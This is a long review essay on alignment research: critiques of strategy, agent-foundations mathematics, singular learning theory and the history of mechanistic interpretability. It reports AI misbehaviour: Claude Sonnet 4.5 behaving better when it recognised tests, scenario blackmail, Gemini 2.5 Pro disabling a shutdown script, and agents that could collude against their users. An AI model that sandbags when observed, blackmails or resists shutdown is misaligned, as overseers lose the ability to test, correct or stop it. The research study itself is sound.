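The most detailed reply came in the discussion below Ngo's post, from a commenter named Sam, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. He defends starting with RLHF as ordinary scientific practice. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether debate had helped or whether any method that used human judgements would have done as well. Kenton and colleagues learned most from the baseline in which the judge had no help, just as comparison with simple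 addition exposed the weakness of the cell models. This is a good argument for studying RLHF first, but it doesn't explain why so much effort stayed there. Some researchers did move on to debate, although none of the experiments described above trained a leading model to debate.

Sam also doubts that anybody can separate alignment from capability. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are failures to do what users want, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products more valuable. He adds that things could be much worse, since today's models mostly refrain from the damage they could do, write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and are of some use on tasks with no checkable answer. Ngo accepts that several things have gone better than people expected but attributes most of them to luck. Another commenter explained the imbalance more simply, saying that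 capability was always easier to advance, especially while models were weak. If so, even a faultless strategy might have produced more capability than alignment. Ngo thinks nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, which makes his own charge hard to prove or refute.

Sam's plan for the future has the same form as amplification. It requires each generation of AI systems not to seize power, and to be honest and capable enough to help people make the next one safe. Ngo objects that developers have no signal of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan can seem to be working until it fails. He suggests asking instead whether each generation gains more power for itself than people gain by using it, though he admits control is difficult to define.

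Ngo's charge about concepts is easier to test than his charge about history, because better concepts should lead to better predictions. One candidate is the *persona*, the idea that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that later training selects among them. Ngo credits this idea mainly to writers outside the large laboratories, while one of his commenters dismissed it as a collection of stories that no evidence could refute. Kutasov and colleagues have since found some evidence that bears on it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training an early version of a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026)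 gave two models identical training in good behaviour and found that they could acquire different values, depending on which specification was described in documents they had been trained on beforehand. The persona idea predicts that the name and the earlier documents would both matter, whereas neither should have mattered much if training only taught a model which actions to avoid. These experiments used ordinary machine learning methods.

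## Can alignment have a theory like those of physics and mathematics?

A commenter on Ngo's 2026 retrospective objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for the simple theories Ngo hopes to find. The commenter thought any such theory would need absurdly simplified assumptions, and even a closer study of human intelligence seemed more useful to them. Ngo replied that before Newton, physics must also have looked too complicated for a law as simple as f = ma. He said the same of life before Darwin, and of mathematical reasoning before Alan Turing described it with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Ngo argued that the greatest theories are simpler than almost anyone could have imagined in advance, so people can't easily tell a messy subject from one that nobody has understood yet. He conceded that some fields have stayed messy, but thought that in many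 others, betting that they would had been a terrible choice.

### Which fields are missing from the list?

Ngo's list contains only successes. It omits psychology, for example. In the 1940s Clark Hull, one of the most influential psychologists in America, modelled his science of behaviour on Newton's *Principia*, deriving theorems from postulates. One of his equations multiplied the strength of a habit by the strength of a drive such as hunger to give the tendency to perform an act. By the 1960s most psychologists had abandoned his system. The list also omits protein folding. Physicists know the forces between atoms, but nobody has found a short rule for predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids, so AlphaFold had to learn from examples. Also missing are the thirty years in which Einstein's trust in simplicity failed him.

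Ngo's reply still answers the objection as the reader put it. If subjects look equally messy beforehand whether or not they have a simple theory, looking messy isn't evidence either way. But the chance of success remains unknown, because nobody knows what share of messy-looking subjects have turned out to have a simple theory. Another commenter pointed out that very few people have seriously tried to build a physics-like theory of intelligence, so their lack of success isn't strong evidence against one.

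Some theories on the list also predict specific events, while others mainly explain. Astronomers use Newton's law to predict where a planet will be next year. Darwin's theory explains why organisms suit their surroundings, but biologists can't use it to predict which species will exist in a million years. A developer about to release a model needs something closer to Newton's law, to predict what that particular network will do in conditions nobody has tested. A theory of intelligence as deep as Darwin's might not make that possible.

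### Cooperation by proof

*Agent foundations* is the attempt to describe mathematically what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. Part of it comes from expected utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions acts as if maximising the average of some quantity, called utility. One condition rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a common reason to expect AI agents to meet this condition. An agent with circular preferences will pay for each swap and end up poorer, so competition may weed out such agents. People have competed for a long time, though, and still regularly break these conditions.

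Another part comes from logic, and its best-known result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets none. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so in a single game both defect and do worse than if both had cooperated. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers players that are computer programs and can read each other's source code.

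A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code. Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can defect against FairBot while it cooperates, as long as its logic proves nothing false. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though it seems circular for each to search for a proof about the other.

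The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The notation □φ means "there is a proof of φ". Löb showed that if one can prove "□φ implies φ", then one can prove φ itself. His argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true".

1. If ψ has a proof, one can also prove that it has one, and the two together give a proof of φ. So □ψ implies □φ.
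2. By assumption □φ implies φ, so □ψ implies φ.
3. But that is exactly what ψ states, so steps 1 and 2 have proved ψ.
4. Since ψ has a proof, φ follows.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so □A implies B and □B implies A. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, so both programs can find it, and both cooperate. The same reasoning doesn't lead them to defect, because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation and defects when it finds none.

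FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores one point less than it would by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator but cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

The programs can be written in different languages and even use different logical systems, but each needs the exact code the other will run and enough time to find the proof. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length. In July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof while checking a list of open problems for Levine. Critch corrected one of the theorem's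 assumptions, and a version of the theorem now has a proof checked in Lean. Nobody yet knows how long the search has to be. If the necessary proofs grow exponentially with the length of the programs, this kind of cooperation will never matter for anything as large as an AI model.

Löb's theorem holds for any two programs, including language models. But a language model's choices depend on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to prove that such a model will cooperate. Companies also rarely show those numbers to their rivals. People who call two models "agents" in a "Prisoner's Dilemma" are therefore using the theorem's vocabulary without being able to apply the theorem. Slepnev wrote in a comment on Ngo's retrospective that he values agent foundations as mathematics and philosophy, but sees little connection between it and the alignment of the AI systems now in development.

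A newer approach uses simulation instead of proofs. A program cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, but the chain stops after 19 simulations on average. This could work even for systems that nobody can analyse, if each were allowed to run the other. Levine warns that AI agents this transparent to one another could also collude against the people they work for.

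### Reading beliefs from behaviour

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine also describes, requires no access to an agent's code. Suppose an AI system chooses between two drugs. Drug A cures 80 per cent of patients who have a certain hidden condition and 20 per cent of the rest, while drug B cures half of all patients. An experimenter varies the share of patients with the condition and tells the system that share. A system that knows these cure rates will switch from B to A when the share passes 50 per cent. If it switches at 60 per cent instead, its estimates of the cure rates must be different, and the switching point gives an equation that those estimates satisfy.

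With enough experiments of this kind, an observer can reconstruct the system's causal model, meaning its assumptions about what causes what. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that chooses almost perfectly under every such change must have an approximately correct causal model of whatever affects its success. A thermostat would fail this test because, if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would respond to cold by making the room colder.

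The result is much closer to something engineers could measure, but it assumes that the observer already knows the agent's goal, which is usually what alignment researchers want to find out. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the agent's goal and its beliefs from its behaviour. A system that switches late may have a belief that drug A is weak, or a goal that counts against using it. The theorem also covers only agents that handle all the changes well, so it will be of little use for understanding capable AI systems if they turn out to fail badly when somebody alters the causes around them.

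### Temperature and other shared concepts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, started from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. They collide so often that a tiny change in one path soon alters all the others, so an observer who knows the exact state of one part of a container can infer almost nothing about the exact state of a distant part. But energy is conserved and spreads out evenly, so both parts have the same temperature. In a sealed container, the temperature is nearly all that anyone can learn about one part by studying the other.

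Wentworth suspects that many ordinary concepts are like temperature. If the world determines which summaries are useful at a distance, people and AI systems should arrive at many of the same ones. Engineers could then hope to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify what it should do.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states the idea with two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a variable used to explain how they are related.

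- *Mediation:* once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both close to zero, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*, and the temperature of a gas comes close to being one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy, because the first must account for everything the two parts have in common and the second contains only what they have in common.

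Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different concepts. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, Bob's must contain it. Only natural latents come with this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his explanation, so Alice's concept has to be something he could work out from either alone.

The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000. Before the first flip, she considers every possible bias equally likely. If most of the first batch are heads, most of the second almost certainly will be too, unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, somebody who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, somebody who knows only the bias has at most about twice that much, or 0.12 bits.

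The mathematics of natural latents applies to any probabilities, so it can be used for concepts as well as gases. But each concept has to be checked against the conditions for a natural latent, and comparing honesty with temperature does not show that honesty meets them. Any small region of a gas is enough to tell its temperature, but one part of a person's life may not be enough to tell whether the person is honest, because people who tell the truth at work sometimes lie at home.

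Even when a natural latent exists, it may be hard to find. Bob might describe a gas by the position and speed of every molecule, and he would then have to calculate the temperature from them. In a neural network, the corresponding calculation could be too difficult to carry out. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents would still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents. Alice and Bob must also have divided the world into the same parts to begin with.

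The programme has also had trouble with a proof. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to cover variables that neither part fully reveals. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs and a person gets goose pimples below the same temperature. Each sign shows whether the room is colder than that, but neither gives the exact temperature. Temperature is not a natural latent of the mirror and the skin in the strict sense, but the cruder variable "colder or warmer" is. They conjectured that a cruder variable of this kind always exists, at least approximately, and announced a proof in August 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step was invalid and they couldn't repair it, so they called the flaw fatal in an update to the post that introduced *Natural Latents*. They published a new proof in August 2026. The theorems about Alice and Bob did not depend on the conjecture,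 but without it they might have applied to far fewer cases.

There is less experimental evidence. *Natural Latents* contains no test on a neural network. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which suggested that different networks come to represent things in similar ways, but the training method could also explain this. Ziyin and Chuang studied simplified networks that have many layers but can compute only linear functions. They proved that ordinary training gives two such networks the same internal representation, up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and learn from different data. Most parameter settings that fit the data perfectly do not produce this match. The match therefore comes from the training method, and a mind that developed in some other way might not share it.

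Researchers could test Wentworth's hypothesis directly by taking two systems that predict the same things equally well, working out from the data which variables meet both conditions, and looking for those variables inside each system. The hypothesis would be in doubt if such variables were rare outside physics, or if they seldom included the concepts people most want an AI system to respect.

### Why training might prefer a simple solution

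A large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and these may lead to different behaviour on new inputs. Levine gives the example of an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Its designers wanted it to collect the coin, but it had learned to move right, as they found when the coin was somewhere else. *Singular learning theory*, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, offers a formula for which solutions learning will favour. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

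F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss on each and λ is its *learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. The solution with the lowest F, called the free energy, is favoured.

The formula describes a Bayesian learner, which weights every possible setting of the network's parameters by how well it predicts the data. A single good setting has a weight of about e^(−nL). The weight of a whole solution also depends on the volume of neighbouring settings that do almost as well, which shrinks roughly as n^(−λ) as n grows. Multiplying this volume by e^(−nL) and taking minus the logarithm gives F.

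The coefficient λ thus reflects how precisely the parameters have to be set. If a model has one parameter w and its loss exceeds the minimum by w², the settings within ε of the best loss form an interval of length 2√ε. This volume shrinks as ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. In traditional statistical models, every further parameter adds another 1/2, but in networks many changes to the parameters have no effect. If the excess loss is a²b², for example, a can take any value when b is zero, and b can take any value when a is zero. Here λ is still 1/2, although there are two parameters.

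Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50, but the simpler one has a loss 0.001 higher. The simpler solution is favoured as long as 0.001n is less than 40 log n, using natural logarithms. With 100,000 examples, its higher loss raises its F by 100 relative to the other solution's, but its lower λ reduces it by 460. The two have equal F at about 530,000 examples, and beyond that the more accurate solution is favoured. The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in F, so another 10,000 examples turn even odds into about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the more accurate solution.

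Physicists call an abrupt change of this kind a phase transition, and the borrowed term is justified here. Free energy in physics is also minus the logarithm of a weighted sum over states, multiplied by the temperature. In Watanabe's formula, nL corresponds to energy and the logarithm of the volume to entropy. Mirowski's complaint that economists copied half of an equation from physics does not apply to Watanabe, who derived his formula from stated assumptions about statistical models.

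However, nobody trains large networks in this Bayesian way. Engineers use gradient descent, which starts from one setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent favours the same solutions. Researchers also speak of phase transitions when a network changes suddenly during training. In the formula, though, the change comes from adding data, whereas training can continue for a long time on the same data.

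### Tests on real networks

Edmund Lau and colleagues published a way to estimate λ for the particular solution a network has reached. They add random noise to gradient descent so that the network's weights move around near the solution, and measure how much the loss rises. Researchers who repeat the estimate during training see λ jump at certain moments, apparently when new internal structure forms.

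In 2025 Liam Carroll and colleagues tested the trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained small networks, similar to language models, to continue series of points. Each series followed a hidden linear rule drawn from a limited set. The networks first learned a general method for any linear rule, then switched to one specialised for the rules in the set. Estimates of λ supported the explanation that the general method was simpler but less accurate on the training problems. The switch came with more training rather than more data, so the explanation still relies on treating training time as if it were data. In 2026 Daniel Murfet and colleagues applied related estimates to Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and found tens of thousands of candidate structures inside it. The method can therefore handle networks of a realistic size, but Levine calls the validation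 of such work so far preliminary.

Sudden changes during training are weak evidence for the theory, because gradient descent can produce them for another reason. In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations for networks that compute only linear functions. With two layers and suitable starting values, the network learns each pattern in the data according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

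where s is the strength of the pattern in the data, a is how much of it the network has learned and τ sets the speed. If a starts close to zero, it hardly changes for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at s. A pattern half as strong takes about twice as long to appear. The loss therefore falls in steps, one for each pattern, and the calculation never mentions λ. To support Watanabe's formula, an experiment has to show that λ predicts something that this simpler account does not, such as which of two equally accurate solutions a network will choose. If networks regularly settled on the one with the larger λ, the formula would be a poor guide to gradient descent.

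Even if the formula holds for gradient descent, the simplest solution may be the wrong one. "Move right" sounds simpler than "find the coin and go to it". Levine proposes a small version of this problem as a test for theorists. The game has one dimension, and the coin is in a random place in some fraction of the training games. The task is to calculate how likely the trained network is to move right when the coin is on its left. Mathematicians can answer this for linear models and, under some conditions, for infinitely wide networks. For ordinary networks, the problem is open even with only two neurons in the hidden layer.

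## What happened when interpretability modelled itself on biology and reverse engineering?

Theorists cannot yet calculate what training will produce, but anyone who has a trained network can inspect it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers can read every number in the network, but training produces those numbers without labels to explain them. The field's founders modelled the task on both biology and the reverse engineering of software, and both models encouraged researchers to search for a network's natural parts. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the effort involves the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Google DeepMind's team gave up on a complete explanation in 2025, and Anthropic's team has since changed its priorities too.

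### The microscope and the compiled program

After microscopes made cells visible, a new science grew up to study them. In *Zoom in*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hoped to start a similar science of neural networks by studying single neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives from the layer below into one number of its own. Working on InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, they claimed that networks contain meaningful *features*, such as a curve or a dog's head, that these features connect in *circuits* that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In one circuit, a neuron detects cars by combining the outputs of neurons that detect windows, bodywork and wheels, with the windows at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

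This list is modelled on the three claims Theodor Schwann made when he set out cell theory in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, that cells are the basic units of living things and that each cell is also a distinct entity. The third, that cells form out of fluid as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues pointed this out themselves, and thought a bold claim could be worth making even if it turned out to be wrong.

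The other analogy comes from software. A programmer writes source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into a binary, machine instructions that people can hardly read. Engineers who have only the binary can often work back to something like the source. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a network's parameters to the binary, its architecture to the machine that runs it, and its *activations* (the numbers its neurons produce on a given input) to the program's memory. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

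The two analogies imply different things about what researchers should find. Biologists expected cells to be real units, common to most living things, but they could learn useful things about an animal without a complete account of it. A reverse engineer has to recover nearly everything, since one missing instruction can change what a program does. But reverse engineers also have a strict test of their work, because they can compile the recovered code and check whether it behaves like the original. Reverse engineering also differs from interpretability in that somebody wrote and understood the source code of a binary, while nobody ever wrote a readable version of a neural network.

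### More concepts than neurons

Researchers soon found neurons that didn't correspond to a single concept. One in InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

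Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two neurons. It can represent them as three arrows of length 1 on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, it measures how far the current activation points along that arrow and treats negative readings as zero. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, each of their readings is only ½. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. In a network with 4,096 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 1/64, so the network could store many more than 4,096 nearly separate concepts.

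*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, neurons are the wrong parts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to find better ones.

1. Researchers run the original model on a great deal of text and record the activations x at one layer, a list of d numbers.
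2. The SAE turns x into a longer list, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list might be eight or thirty times as long as x, and each entry fᵢ is the strength of one candidate feature.
3. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Σ fᵢvᵢ + c, where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and has length 1.
4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.
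5. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is strongest, give it a name, and test the name by, for example, forcing the feature on and watching what the model writes.

The first term in step 4 is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. Without the penalty, an SAE could copy every neuron with zero error, using one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values, and we would learn nothing from the result. But the penalty also makes the SAE understate the strength of concepts. If a concept has strength a and the SAE records it as f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the SAE records a concept of strength 1 as 0.9 and misses anything weaker than 0.1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still trade sparsity against error.

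The sparsity penalty can also favour features that the network does not use. Suppose the network represents "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Recording a red triangle with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for red triangles would have strength √2 and incur a penalty of only about 1.41λ, so an SAE with spare features will tend to learn it.

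Early results were still very encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic tried the method on a small one-layer language model and had a person rate how understandable its neurons and SAE features were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. The next year it found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed that feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

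### What does a smaller error mean?

Researchers can apply a version of the reverse engineer's strict test to an SAE by replacing x with x̂ in the model and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer, with the best SAEs of the time, usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Explaining a whole circuit would mean inserting SAEs at several layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

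Published figures made SAEs' errors look small. Many papers compared the damage from using an SAE with the damage from deleting a whole layer, and reported the share avoided. If deleting the layer raises a model's loss from 2 to 12, and using the SAE raises it only to 2.3, the SAE has avoided 97 per cent of the damage. But the model may have needed most of its training to get from 2.3 to 2. Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that the usual figures were misleadingly high. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs, and guessed that they could be useful despite the errors.

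Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and described the result in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team had measured progress by how little error an SAE made at a given sparsity. New designs reduced this error, but in the first six months the team learned little about whether SAEs gave a readable account of a model. Zero error would have been wonderful, but nobody could say how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it.

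The team learned much more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects one property in a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. DeepMind predicted that a probe built from a few readable SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. In another study, SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they were the worse option when the data was only in English. Attempts to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model also went poorly.

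SAEs were more useful when researchers did not know what to look for. Researchers studying why models make up facts found some features that were active on names the model could answer questions about, and others that were active on names it could not. Strengthening the first kind caused the model to make up answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, and strengthening the second caused it to decline simple questions it could otherwise answer. Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that a researcher who already has a target should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. Cell biologists also found that a simpler method, addition, outperformed their foundation models.

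Even when a feature looks convincing, researchers need a control to compare it with. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan contains thousands of spots, and the standard analysis did not correct for how many would appear active by chance. According to Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, SAEs, probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. Finding a theme in a feature's top examples therefore shows little unless features from an untrained network do worse on the same test. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as neuroscientists learned to do.

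### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

DeepMind's main example of useful work came from Anthropic, a competitor. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Training on situations much like those in the tests may have helped it recognise them.

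Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by *steering*. Researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, only one of which suggests a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The result is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". Lindsey's team subtracted that direction while the model worked through the scenarios. This only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, but the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

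Google DeepMind points out that the direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness, in which case the steering would have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal, though DeepMind doubts that this happened. The true rate could also be higher than 8 per cent, since some awareness remained. Either way, a score of zero had clearly been misleading, and steering was the best method anyone had for showing it. SAEs did no better, although researchers had worked on them for years partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. Lindsey's team also did not need to decompose the model for the audit, and they understood very little of what Sonnet was computing.

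### Proxy tasks

Google DeepMind now asks researchers to choose a *North Star*, a real goal such as stopping future models from acting differently when they are being tested, and then a proxy task on which they can make measurable progress today. They should first try the methods that need the fewest resources. They should also limit exploratory work, ideally to two weeks, then look for a task that could confirm any insight from that work, and move on if they can't find one.

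A proxy task can still test understanding. In one exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged teams to find it. But the teams' data included some suspicious training documents, so they could have done part of the task with a good search engine. DeepMind warns of the same danger in its own approach. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a badly chosen test but miss a model that lies more carefully.

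Sometimes the cheapest method is enough. DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of mathematics problems, would sometimes disable a script that was about to shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and shut down. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. Nobody needed to look at an activation. (Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

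### In defence of ambition and of exploration

The best argument for aiming at complete understanding is that partial methods can find a fault but cannot show that no others remain, which is what alignment researchers ultimately want to know. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that working out what models are thinking is of overriding importance, and in 2025 he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. DeepMind's team does not rule out that the ambitious programme will succeed. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs and accept that the largest discoveries may come from it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it. Richard Ngo objected that planning for results within ten years steers people away from deep discoveries.

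Lindsey's approach falls between the two. His team of five starts with a question, such as what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and tries every tool it has until something interesting turns up. The Sonnet work began when somebody wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not change how often it resorted to blackmail, so a score based on what the model wrote would not have led the team to the finding. The Assistant work took a month or two to produce the testable claim that strengthening one direction would make a model harder to manipulate. Lindsey uses objective tasks to check an idea at the end but is wary of using them earlier. DeepMind's team admires the results but credits them partly to taste and partly to early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to find.

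Dan Hendrycks, who had campaigned for safety benchmarks, was less forgiving of the years spent on SAEs, calling the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blaming the community's reverence for Olah. He deserves some credit, since he left interpretability off his 2021 list of problems in machine learning safety because he doubted this approach. In 2023 he also co-wrote a paper that found directions for concepts such as honesty by contrasting prompts, much as Lindsey's team later did with awareness of testing. But it would have been hard to show others in 2023 why they should expect SAEs to disappoint, because the median feature had just scored 12 out of 14 and nobody had yet run the tests that SAEs later failed.

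### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the original circuits paper, now thinks the field took a wrong turn for a different reason. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across neurons for dogs, and *Zoom In* presented it as a case of superposition. They assumed that later neurons recombined the car feature. Cammarata reports that none do, and that he never saw a second example.

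He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, while 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many neurons that look mixed turn out to have developed in steps. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

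If he is right, SAEs were built to solve a problem that hardly existed, and the microscope was the better tool. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where he draws the line between one job and two. The "diy" neuron shows why that line is hard to draw, because a determined reader can connect almost any two ideas. One remedy, suggested by the dead salmon study, is to have people judge real neurons and artificial mixtures without knowing which is which. Cammarata also works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

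A related Goodfire study found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but points out that interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody expected. An explanation that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not cover those situations.

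### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published that December, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at levels other than single components. Anthropic needs to find out why its models have done things such as attack real computer systems, and it is hard to judge whether a model knew what it was doing without looking inside it.

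Lindsey raises another complication for DeepMind's advice to start with methods that take little effort. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind solved its shutdown puzzle by reading what Gemini wrote. As reading a model's written reasoning becomes less reliable, tools that read activations will matter more, whether or not they count as reverse engineering.

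SAEs are still among those tools. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as valuable for studying worrying transcripts but unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of active features, many of which concern only grammar or wording. One experiment averaged the activations over a whole conversational turn before training the SAE. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the new features as a full description 77 per cent of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for the ordinary features. Neither score measures whether an auditor would catch more misbehaviour. Other new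 tools do not use a dictionary of features. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that uses a single linear map at each layer to read out which concepts are represented in a model partway through its reasoning.

### Was the picture wrong, or the measure?

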